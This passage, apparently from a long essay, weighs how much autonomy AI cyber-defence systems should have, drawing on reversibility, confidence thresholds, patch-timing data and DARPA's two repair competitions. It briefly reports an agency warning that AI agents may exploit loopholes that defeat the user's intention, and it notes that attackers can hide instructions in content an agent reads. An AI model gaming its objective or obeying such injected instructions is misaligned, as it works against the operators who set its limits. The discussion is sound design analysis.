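*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a response system that takes only reversible actions by itself and must write a reversal script for each one. It classes cutting off a user's live session as reversible, but that would probably count as irreversible under Zeltser's test, because the software can't log the user back in or recover unsaved work.

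*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that an action's reversibility depends on how hard it is to undo in practice, whoever authorised it. A purged mailbox, for example, is just as hard to restore if a manager approved the purge. Changing the action can help more than requiring approval. Zeltser would let the AI handle routine removals alone if it moved suspicious emails to a recoverable quarantine instead of purging them.

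### What the action touches and how far it reaches

An action that is harmless on a laptop can be disastrous on a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's login. *Governing Autonomous Response*, a guide from the security vendor Vijilan, requires human approval for actions on domain controllers, critical production systems and executives' accounts, however high the software's confidence level.

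The hard case for the rule is a domain controller that an intruder has already taken over. The intruder may be able to create accounts and reach almost every machine, so the rule requires waiting when delay is most dangerous. A company could let the software disable the account the intruder is using and keep an engineer on call to decide about the controller. Ghanem is more permissive about production machines in general, and would let software isolate one without human approval if the company has tested a way to restore it automatically.

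A limit on numbers has a similar weakness. In Zeltser's sample policy, an AI with a good record may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval. A false alarm would disconnect at most five people. But in a real outbreak across 300 workstations, the software would have to wait for approval with 295 still connected.

The number of machines an action affects can also be a misleading measure of disruption. Blocking one domain name is a single action, but if the company's file-sharing service uses that domain, the block interrupts everyone's work.

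### How sure the tool is

According to Vijilan's guide, confidence determines how often the software is wrong, and the scope of its actions determines how much harm a mistake does. But a detector's accuracy can make its alerts seem more reliable than they are. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a real attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events. Among 1,000 events, it will raise about one correct alert and ten false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are real. A company setting a confidence threshold for automatic action therefore needs to know how often alerts with a given score have proved correct on its own network.

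Gonen Fink proposes in CRN to automate the response to known threats. Remote-access programs are a hard case for this proposal, because defence software may identify one with certainty and still be wrong about whether a technician or an intruder is using it.

For a patch, confidence depends on the checks. Ghanem warns that an AI model checking another model's work may miss the same flaws if the two learned from similar data. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

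**ρ = the checker's miss rate on the author's own flaws ÷ its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere**

Suppose an AI writes a flawed patch 10% of the time, and a second AI misses 10% of the flaws that testers plant in other code. If their errors were independent, 1% of all patches would be flawed and still pass the check. But if the second AI misses 40% of the first one's flaws, 4% of all patches would be flawed and still pass, and ρ would be 4.

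A second opinion from a similar model is a weak reason to skip human approval. Ghanem prefers checks that follow fixed rules, such as sanitizers, because they don't share a model's blind spots. But these checks detect only the types of flaw their designers had in mind.

### Six actions under the three positions

The table gives each position in its plainest form, although many supporters make exceptions. The last column draws on Ghanem, Zeltser and Vijilan.

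| Action | Act without approval | Keep a person's approval | Delegate within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a domain name | Block at once | Block names on a list that staff have approved; ask about others | Block alone, with automatic expiry |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Isolate at once | Ask, except perhaps in the first seconds of an attack | Isolate alone on a high-confidence alert, up to five per incident |
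| Purge a suspicious email from every mailbox | Purge at once | Ask | Quarantine alone; ask before purging |
| Disable the chief executive's account | Disable at once | Ask | Ask, however strong the evidence |
| Isolate a domain controller | Isolate at once | Ask | Ask, with an engineer on call |
| Install an AI-written patch on production servers | Install once it passes the tests | Ask, after a developer has reviewed the patch | Install on a small first group if an independent check passes and rollback is automatic; otherwise ask |

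Delegation within limits still requires human approval before the system acts on the chief executive's account or the domain controller. It therefore offers little to someone who thinks waiting is most dangerous in those cases.

### Permitted actions can still do harm

A reversible action may still do damage while it lasts. An administrator can reconnect a hospital workstation in a minute, but the nurses may lose an hour before anyone works out why it went offline. Zeltser would therefore let AI act alone only if someone can reverse the action faster than the damage spreads. The time needed to reverse it has to include the time it takes to notice the mistake. In Zeltser's sample policy, every isolation triggers a message to the manager on call, and the help desk can release the machine within minutes.

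Automatic expiry also limits the harm from a wrong block. But if the alert was correct and nobody looks at it in time, the block will expire and let the intruder back in.

Small permitted actions can also add up to a large one. With a limit of five workstations per incident, 40 false alarms in a night could disconnect 200 workstations. Zeltser requires approval for a single command that combines a permitted action with a restricted one, but this doesn't cover a long series of permitted commands. A company could also limit the total number disconnected across all incidents.

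An autonomous defence system could also check each action against the current state of the network. Suppose a firm has two DNS servers, which translate the names of websites and machines into network addresses. Isolating one does little harm, but isolating both could stop most of the firm's work. *SENTINEL-RL* describes testing each containment action on a simulated copy of the network, partly to avoid isolating the only active DNS server. If the copy is up to date, this check should stop the system from isolating the second server after the first.

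### The software may judge which rule applies

Even if designers or operators write the rules, as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies advise, the software often supplies the facts a rule depends on, such as whether a machine is a workstation and how strong the evidence is. If the software gets one of these facts wrong, it may act alone when its owner meant it to ask for approval. ASD (2026) also warned in August that AI agents may find loopholes that let them achieve an objective while defeating the user's intention.

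The best reply is to enforce the limit outside the agent. A company can remove the agent's power to purge emails and have the mail system hold each purge request until a person approves it. The limit then holds however the agent classifies the action. Zeltser acknowledges that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run.

Zeltser also recommends human approval for any costly or irreversible action when the AI reads untrusted content, because an attacker could hide instructions in that content. Defence software constantly reads attackers' emails and files, so applying this rule strictly would remove much of its autonomy. As an alternative in such cases, Zeltser suggests tighter limits on which systems the agent can reach and change.

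### Limits tend to widen

Owners have reason to let a tool do more if it makes few mistakes. In Zeltser's sample policy, three months of accurate isolations under supervision can justify letting the AI isolate workstations on its own. That may be too little evidence, because a tool that is wrong 5% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of getting 30 isolations in a row right. A good record on laptops is also weak evidence about rare failures on more important machines.

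Zeltser's plan has several safeguards against this. Every permission expires on a set date, after which the AI needs approval again until the accountable person renews the permission. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for withdrawing it. According to Zeltser's summary for the training organisation SANS, a major change to the AI model also reopens the decision, because the AI earned its permission under the old version. Ghanem would record the name of the person who approved each widening of the limits.

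These rules make the widening visible, but they still rely on someone examining the evidence. Zeltser intends the inconvenience of an expired permission to prompt a quick decision. But a busy manager could renew it without looking at the record, just as critics say people rubber-stamp individual actions.

### Where the agreement ends

The middle position has support from people who otherwise disagree. Among vendors, Aubley and Fink want much more automation but still reserve some decisions for people. Vijilan advises customers to start with software that only recommends actions, then automate the narrowest and most reversible ones.

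The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and reducing an agent's autonomy after failures. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do but can still do much with it. The centre's planned Cyber Shield would use agents, under the control of individual organisations, to find and mitigate vulnerabilities "beyond human scale", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

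Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for several years. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a summary of the 2023 report by Lohn and colleagues, recommended setting thresholds for authorising autonomous action. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) includes a level at which AI carries out defined tasks and analysts handle only exceptional cases.

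The position appeals partly because it leaves the thresholds open. Ghanem, for example, lets each organisation decide what counts as "low" or "high" for each of the framework's criteria. Depending on how much it trusts AI, a company could allow nearly everything or almost nothing and still call this delegation within limits. Frank's essay in The Cipher Brief and the joint guidance from the Australian agency and its partners both separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. Yet Frank worries that requiring human approval will make defenders lose, while the agencies would confine AI agents to low-risk tasks.

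Supporters also disagree about whether software may ever take an irreversible action alone. *SENTINEL-RL* rules it out. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a level of autonomy at which agents may take consequential or irreversible actions within policies that people have authorised in advance. The people who design those policies then bear the responsibility, since nobody supervises each step.

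Limits set in advance help least when an action is both urgent and irreversible. Suppose an intruder is copying a shop's customer records, and the only quick way to stop the theft is to kill the program that takes orders, which would destroy any unsaved orders. Forbidding the defence software to do this would let the theft continue until a person responds, but allowing it would mean that a false alarm could destroy real orders. The shop still has to judge which loss is more likely and which would be worse, as it would without limits.

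## Is human approval what makes defence too slow?

Removing human approval would make defence much faster only if waiting for a person is a large part of the delay. For patches, this is probably not the case in most companies, which spend longer finding the affected machines, testing the patch and waiting for a suitable time to install it. For containment, waiting for a person can take up nearly all the time between an alert and the response.

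### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

The Zero Day Clock, the tracker that Frank cites, measures the "time to exploit" for each flaw from its appearance in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest exploit in any of several public sources. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the Clock. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*, the Clock used 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, and the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* put the 2026 figure at about a day.

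The data probably exaggerate this fall. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) points out that almost nobody was tracking exploitation in 2018. CISA, for example, didn't start its catalogue of exploited flaws until 2021. If a flaw was disclosed and exploited in 2018 but nobody recorded the exploitation until CISA listed it in 2021, the Clock would show a three-year delay. Recent figures may be too low. If the Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, its 2026 median can't yet include a flaw disclosed in 2026 that attackers first exploit in 2028.

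It is also unclear what the Clock counts as an exploit. Its description of its method includes demonstration code posted on GitHub, a software-sharing site, but acknowledges that such code is not the same as a working attack. A version quoted by jericho.blog leaves demonstration code out. The Clock is also part of a campaign, and Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* lists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, who worked with a third author on the 2025 essay that Frank also cites. Frank's two sources on speed are therefore not fully independent.

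Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time to exploit from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean was minus seven days in 2025, compared with minus one day in 2024. A negative figure means that attackers, on average, struck before a patch existed. Two other security companies, VulnCheck and Rapid7, measure how long a flaw takes to reach a list of known exploited flaws, and Penligent warns against treating such figures as interchangeable.

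| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | Release of the patch | First exploitation | −7 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication of the flaw | First public sign of an exploit | About 1 day (2026) |
| Rapid7, median | Publication of a serious flaw | Listing by CISA | 5 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck, median | Publication of the flaw | Listing as exploited | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

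The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit nine flaws one day after the patch and a tenth flaw 79 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although users had a day to install the fix for nine of the ten flaws.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) is a better guide to how often attackers exploit flaws before public disclosure. It covers 52 flaws with known exploitation dates. Attackers had exploited 26 of them before disclosure, including a Windows flaw they used 182 days beforehand. Qualys acknowledges that the sample may lean towards high-profile flaws.

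Faster installation can't stop an attack that comes before the patch is released. Defenders would have to find the flaw before attackers do, block the malicious input or contain the intruder afterwards. But these figures are all based on the first attack anywhere. A spy agency might use an unknown flaw against five targets, while millions of other users aren't attacked until the flaw becomes public. Those users still benefit from installing the patch quickly.

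### Exploits built from patches

Attackers can also use AI to turn a new patch into an exploit. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first case of attackers doing this with no human in the loop (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The attackers' framework compared popular web software before and after each patch, then drafted and ran an exploit for any likely flaw. The researchers found the framework on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims.

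Riley does not say how long this framework takes to turn a patch into an exploit. The case therefore shows that attackers have automated the whole process, but not how many hours defenders have to respond.

Riley's article does include timings for two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Attackers were already using them as zero-days in late August 2026. Security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a separate campaign, probably also built with language models, that hit hundreds of organisations. An organisation that installed the patch within three days would have avoided that campaign, but not the earlier attacks.

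### Where the defender's time goes

Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations and is summarised in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. A 2021 CISA directive gave US federal agencies two weeks by default to fix newly discovered flaws in that catalogue.

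*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a much shorter median of nine days. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching records and sells software that automates patching. The two medians probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon measures the time to patch a flaw fully. A company can patch half its machines in nine days and still take weeks to patch the last one.

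Approval doesn't easily explain the delay in fixing these last machines. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a toolkit for building Java programs, Qualys found that machines took an average of 266 days to fix, 5.4 times the median, which puts the median at about seven weeks. Qualys blames forgotten servers, remote laptops and machines that teams kept postponing. If one manager's signature had been the obstacle, most machines would have received the patch soon after the manager signed.

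The workload has also grown. Abbasi counts 527 million instances of known exploited flaws in 2025, up from 69 million in 2022, partly because Qualys covered more organisations. The nine-day median held steady, but the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35% in a year. runZero's *Beyond Bugs* quotes Verizon's suggestion that patching may have reached a practical "speed of light", since organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week.

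Abbasi attributes that limit to human triage, maintenance windows and approval, and concludes that companies need autonomous repair. The figures don't separate the three causes, so they can't show how much time dropping approval alone would save. They also predate the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes. If AI has increased the number of patches since then, triage and testing may now take longer.

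### What removing approval would save

An invented company shows how the steps interact. It installs patches during one maintenance window a week.

| Step | Average time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor writes and releases the patch | Before the count starts | Faster work by the vendor |
| Triage: finding affected machines and judging the urgency | 2 days | An accurate inventory that software can search |
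| Testing | 3 days | Automatic tests on copies of the machines |
| Approval | 1 day | An approver on call, or no approval |
| Waiting for the maintenance window | 3.5 days | More frequent windows |
| Installing and restarting | 1 hour | Software that can update without a restart |

The total is about nine and a half days. Without approval it falls to about eight and a half, a saving of roughly 11%.

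For any one patch, though, removing approval usually saves either no time or a full week. Suppose the window is early on Sunday. If testing ends on Wednesday and the manager approves the patch on Thursday, the patch still waits until Sunday, as it would have without approval. If testing ends on Saturday afternoon and approval takes a day, the patch misses Sunday's window and waits another week. When testing is equally likely to end at any time, a one-day approval causes a missed window in one case out of seven, so the average saving is one-seventh of seven days, or one day.

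Other changes save more:

| Policy | Average delay after release |
|---|---|
| Current process | 9.5 days |
| Drop approval only | 8.5 days |
| Keep approval but install on any day | 6 days |
| Keep approval, cut triage and testing to 4 hours in total, and install at once | 29 hours |
| The same, with an approver who answers within 15 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same, with no approval | 5 hours |

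Removing human approval alone would usually leave this company exposed to a campaign that starts four days after disclosure, as in the PaperCut case. Automating the other steps would protect it even if approval took a full day, provided the vendor released the patch on the day of disclosure.

Approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps get faster. In the 29-hour process it takes 24 hours, so a company facing attacks within a day would have good reason to shorten it. But having an approver on call saves almost as much time as removing approval, if one person can handle the number of patches. Few companies are near this level of automation. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach*, only 6% of organisations reported fully automated workflows.

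The example also leaves out the extra hours a staged rollout would take. Some companies test for weeks because an earlier patch broke something, so cutting testing to a few hours has its own risks.

### PHP2Shell: an emergency with no patch to approve

In October 2026, news leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

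Attack attempts began before the PHP patches were ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reports, including Amazon's finding of an attempt on 17 October. The first attempt on the decoy servers described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) came about 16 hours before the PHP team's scheduled patch release at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Until the patches came out, a company that required no human approval would still have had nothing to install.

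Owners could still take their sites offline, and some did. They could also block a type of request that the attacks used, but this would stop visitors from uploading files, and a PHP developer whom Tsai quotes warned that only patching would work. Software could have applied the block within seconds. Whether it should have done so without human approval depends on the site, because a news site might manage without uploads for a day while an insurer that receives claims through its website might not.

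Speed mattered more once the patches were out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. An automatic updater would have helped then, but many owners first needed their hosting company or operating system supplier to prepare the update.

Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP. OffSeq lists affected versions going back to 5.4, but the PHP team's new releases covered only 8.2 and later. Owners running an older version might need to find a fix adapted separately for it or move to a newer version, which can break the website's own code. That requires testing and repair, whoever approves the change.

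The "mass activity" consisted of attempts, and far fewer attacks are known to have succeeded. OffSeq's decoys could record attempts but could not be taken over. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* says that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoys that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. It is hard to tell how much quick patching, sites going offline and the difficulty of the exploit each contributed to the low number of known break-ins. Some successful break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

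PHP2Shell also shows why the time to first exploit can be misleading. Amazon first saw exploitation four days before the patch was released, which makes the time minus four days. But most of the recorded activity came after the release, when owners could already install the patch.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found them faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

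This weakens the claim that defenders need full autonomy to survive. But good practice includes installing patches promptly, and Verizon's figures show that organisations often fail to do this. A company that can't patch fast enough by hand may need automation to meet that standard. The NCSC's judgment also covers only the attacks it had seen, which may not include the most skilful ones.

### When the intruder is already inside

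Containment doesn't have to wait for a vendor, a test period or a maintenance window. Once an alert appears, software can isolate a laptop in seconds, so a 20-minute wait for an analyst's approval is almost the whole delay.

Advocates of faster containment can point to another M-Trends figure, on how quickly criminals hand over access to a network. One group often breaks in and passes the access to a second, which may steal data or encrypt the victim's files for ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

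The figure measures a transfer from one criminal group to another, and the damage may come much later. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. This does not require AI, and Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. By September 2026, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

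The faster hand-off still leaves the defender less time. In 2022 an analyst might have had most of a working day to deal with a minor infection before a more dangerous group arrived. Now that group's tools may be in place before the analyst opens the alert. Kutscher advises companies to treat routine alerts as signs of an imminent second intrusion and to act before a human attacker starts work. Software could do this by isolating the machine on the first alert, although it would be acting on weaker evidence.

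Many intrusions last far longer than any approval takes. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median for espionage was 122 days. If no alert appears for 14 days, a 20-minute approval adds about 0.1% to the intruder's time inside, so better detection would help much more.

But sometimes the software raises an alert and nobody reads it. Suppose the accounting firm's laptop triggers one at 7 p.m. on Friday, and the firm has no staff on duty until 8 a.m. on Monday. The intruder has 61 hours, even if the analyst needs only a minute to decide on Monday. A bank with analysts on duty all night might lose ten minutes by requiring approval to isolate a laptop. The accounting firm therefore has much more to gain from automatic isolation, unless it can pay an outside company to watch its alerts at the weekend.

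## From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge: what machines repaired unaided

Faster patching helps only if the patches work, and without human approval, a system must get them right on its own. DARPA tested this ability in two competitions, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. The competitors were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In both finals, the teams that built the systems could not intervene until the contest was over.

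### Seven machines in Las Vegas

Mike Walker, a programme manager at DARPA, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, and more than 100 teams entered. In the qualifying round of June 2015, each system received 131 deliberately flawed programs and had 24 hours to attack and rewrite them. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94. It came ninth, and only seven teams advanced.

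A patch could do well in this round without removing the flaw, because the organisers tested it with attacks written for the original program. Team Shellphish (2017), a group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, described two of its tools in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*. One found the instruction where a program crashed and added a check that made the program exit quietly instead. The other put thousands of unused bytes into the program's memory, so an attack prepared for the old layout missed its target.

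The seven finalists competed on a stage in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, with an air gap between their computers and the outside world. Communications of the ACM reported that the only data link across the gap was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs.

The final lasted 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. Every machine ran its own copies of the same network services, up to 15 at a time and 82 in all. The organisers had written the services for the contest and gave them to the machines as compiled programs, without the source code. The services ran on DECREE, a simple operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request from programs.

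Each machine could patch its own copy of a service and attack the copies its rivals were running. To prove a flaw, it had to either crash a rival's service in a controlled way, as an attacker might when taking over a program, or read four bytes of secret data. DARPA gave all seven machines every patched program so they could look for weaknesses in each other's repairs.

### When a correct patch loses points

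Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who helped to design the scoring, explained it in *House Rules*. In each round, a machine earned points for each service by this formula:

**score = availability × security × evaluation × 100**

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a patch broke one of the service's functions or made it use noticeably more memory or computing time.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round, and 1 if any did.
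- Evaluation measured success in attack. It was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke into, so breaking into two of them gave 1.33.

In the round when a machine installed a patch, the service's availability and score were both zero. The organisers wanted to reproduce the disruption of taking a real service offline.

Suppose a service stays in play for ten rounds, the minimum, and the machine defending it makes no attacks. The machine can either leave the service unpatched or spend round 3 installing a patch that works perfectly.

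| What happens | Points without the patch | Points with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| No rival breaks in | 10 × 200 = 2,000 | 9 × 200 = 1,800 |
| No rival breaks in, but the patch cuts availability to 0.95 | 2,000 | 2 × 200 + 7 × 190 = 1,730 |
| An attack would succeed in rounds 9 and 10 | 8 × 200 + 2 × 100 = 1,800 | 1,800 |
| An attack would succeed from round 4 onwards | 3 × 200 + 7 × 100 = 1,300 | 1,800 |

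Installing a patch before any attack loses 200 points but saves 100 in each round in which the patch stops an attack. It therefore raises the score only if the patch stops attacks in more than two rounds.

Price and colleagues found that rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services in the final. At that rate, patching every service in advance breaks even only if each patch on an attacked service stops about eight rounds of attacks. The ten-round service in the example has only seven rounds left after its patch, too few to break even. Services in the real contest lasted about 17 rounds on average, according to data that the blogger fuzyll (2016) analysed in *the only winning move*, so patching in advance could still be worthwhile if rivals attacked early.

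Waiting for an attack before patching was usually better. A service under attack earned only 100 points a round, so taking it offline for a round lost 100 points, and one safe round afterwards made up the loss. But the machine had to detect the attack, which Team Shellphish found very difficult to do reliably.

The inequality given earlier for the advocates' case includes only the harm done by wrong actions. In the contest, correct actions also carried a penalty, just as a correct patch disrupts a real server that has to restart to load it. When attackers are unlikely to use a flaw, that disruption is a reason to delay the patch, whether or not a person has to approve it.

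### The winner that stopped halfway

DARPA (2016) awarded the $2 million first prize to Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, which scored 270,042 points. Xandra, from the team TECHx, won $1 million with 262,036, and Team Shellphish's Mechanical Phish won $750,000 with 254,452. The lowest of the seven scores was 236,248.

Mayhem won even though it broke down. It captured its last points from a rival in round 49, and fuzyll reports that it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. But its services kept running, and rivals rarely broke into them.

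To see how much this mattered, fuzyll calculated the score of an imaginary machine that did nothing from the start. Mayhem's score matched that machine's in every round from 71 to 94. The machine would have finished with 258,500 points, enough for third place. Team Shellphish made a similar calculation and got 255,678, which would also have come third. Both figures may be slightly too high, since some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked against a machine that never patched.

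Mechanical Phish's builders expected rivals to break into about 70% of the services, so they programmed it to patch every one. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 services but had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it too much. The team had decided not to test for these problems during the contest because fewer than 2% of patches in practice runs had either one.

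Team Shellphish estimated that downtime after patching lost Mechanical Phish about 17,000 points. The team also calculated that the machine would have placed second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each service only after attacking rivals' copies of it. The reason to patch at that point was that a rival could learn from the attack and send it back.

Mechanical Phish also suffered the kind of chain reaction that Durbin fears. In round 39 it patched one service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services then fell sharply, so it withdrew every patch it had installed. Its score dropped from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next, and took three more rounds to recover. Team Shellphish blames the contest's measurements, in which one service could affect the readings for another, and two other teams told Shellphish they had seen the same effect.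 A person might have questioned the readings when a dozen unrelated patches seemed to fail at once.

Mayhem patched much less, replacing only ten programs by Team Shellphish's count. David Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might do better to leave the flawed original running unless the program seemed to be under attack.

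Doing nothing scored well largely because the attackers were weak. Leaving a known flaw open would be a much worse choice against the attackers who hit hundreds of organisations within four days of the PaperCut disclosure. Still, the result shows that a system that patches everything it can may do worse than one that chooses carefully what to patch, even when most of its patches work.

The contest gives less evidence on whether the patches were safe. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. But Team Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on rivals' patched programs, because they could contain code designed to crash or slow the analysis tools, and it knew of no other team that ran such analysis. Several teams had also programmed their machines to plant back doors, hidden means of entry, in their own patches.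 If a rival copied such a patch, the team that wrote it could break into the copy, but this trick did not work on any machine.

The next day, Mayhem entered the DEF CON hacking conference's annual contest against 14 human teams. It came last with 72,047 points, close behind the fourteenth-placed team's 73,368 but far below the winners' 113,555. Brumley notes that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. According to ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, the contest used the same platform as the Cyber Grand Challenge that year, so Mayhem was competing in a format it had been built for.

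Mechanical Phish also took part, assisting Shellphish's human players, according to Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) in *Mechanical Phish*. The team came tenth, although it's impossible to tell from the final scores how much the machine contributed.

In DARPA's 2016 announcement of the preliminary result, Walker called the final a ["proof of principle"] for defence at machine speed. But the programs the machines defended were small and artificial, and nobody outside the contest used them.

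### Real code and language models

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the US health research agency ARPA-H, moved the test to real open-source software. Unlike the 2016 machines, its systems could read the source code and use large language models, and they did not attack each other. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven.

The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, February 2026). Its authors had the organisers' data and the finalists' code, but some work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest, and another, Taesoo Kim, is the first-named author of the winning team's own paper.

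In the scored final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human access. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers set 53 challenges. Five did not count towards the scores because the organisers had supplied no harness for them, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. The other 48 came from 24 software projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark.

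In 32 of the 48 challenges, a system had six hours to examine a recent change to the code. In the other 16, it had 12 hours to search a whole program. The organisers planted 63 flaws. Most were modelled on old, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities but newly written, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, and a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

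| Submission | Points available |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's report of a flaw is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A grouping of the proof, patch and report that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points for a proof, patch or verdict fell steadily over time, reaching half at the deadline. Patches earned the most points because they help developers the most, while a wrong grouping lost points because it would waste developers' time.

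The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by an accuracy factor:

**m = 1 − (1 − r)⁴**

Here r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32%. The organisers kept the penalty light to encourage teams to experiment. For a project such as curl, whose developers must read every patch they receive, a source of patches that was wrong half the time would lose much more than 6% of its value.

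### One repair loop, three designs

All seven systems repaired flaws by much the same procedure. Applied to the web server from the earlier example, which mishandles a negative message length, it works as follows:

1. **Find the root cause.** A language model reads the sanitizer's report and the surrounding code to work out why a length of minus one leads to a stray write. Four of the seven systems made this a separate step.
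2. **Write the patch.** The model proposes a change, such as refusing invalid lengths.
3. **Build the program.** If the changed code doesn't compile, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.
4. **Rerun the proofs.** The system sends the inputs that used to crash the server. If any still does, the patch goes back too.
5. **Run the project's tests.** One team, 42-b3yond-6ug, skipped this step.
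6. **Submit.** The system first removes duplicates, since one patch may fix several crashes.

The number of proofs used in the fourth step makes a large difference. If the system has found a crash with minus two as well as minus one, it will reject a patch that refuses only minus one. Trail of Bits' system tried up to 15 variants for each type of error, while the system from another team, Lacrosse, tried one. The organisers then ran each submitted patch against all the teams' proofs and their own, so a patch could pass its own team's checks and still fail the organisers' tests.

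Some systems added further checks. Shellphish, which had returned with a new system, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for other crashes. Three teams had a language model review at least some of their patches to judge whether they were genuine repairs.

Each repair attempt takes longer when the program is slow to build. Wireshark has nearly five million lines of code, and building it took about eight minutes even on a machine with 128 processor cores. Zhang and colleagues describe a Wireshark flaw that Team Atlanta's software could repair in the laboratory but not in the contest, where building the program used up most of the 30 minutes allowed for each flaw.

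The top three teams organised patching differently. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, used eight patching agents. Six were its own, and the other two, Aider and SWE-agent, were existing general programming tools. The system stopped work on a flaw as soon as any agent produced a patch that passed its checks. The team reasoned that different agents would succeed on different flaws, and that a mixture would be more robust than any single agent.

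Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final, fixed the order of work in advance and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. It used separate agents to find the cause, write the patch, fetch relevant code and learn from failed attempts. It also avoided the most powerful reasoning models, expecting a cheaper model to be good enough if the problem was split into small pieces.

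Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, gave its agents more freedom. They kept a list of suspected flaws, discarded the unlikely ones and tried to prove and patch the rest. An agent writing a patch could ask another agent questions about the code. The system could also patch a suspected flaw without proving it, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes and checking how well its patches for proven flaws had done.

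Trail of Bits' fixed workflow was closer to automation and Theori's agents were closer to autonomy, by the distinction drawn at the start. All three designs ran without human approval.

### What the scores show

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin. The numbers of accurate patches below follow from the totals and percentages that Zhang and colleagues report.

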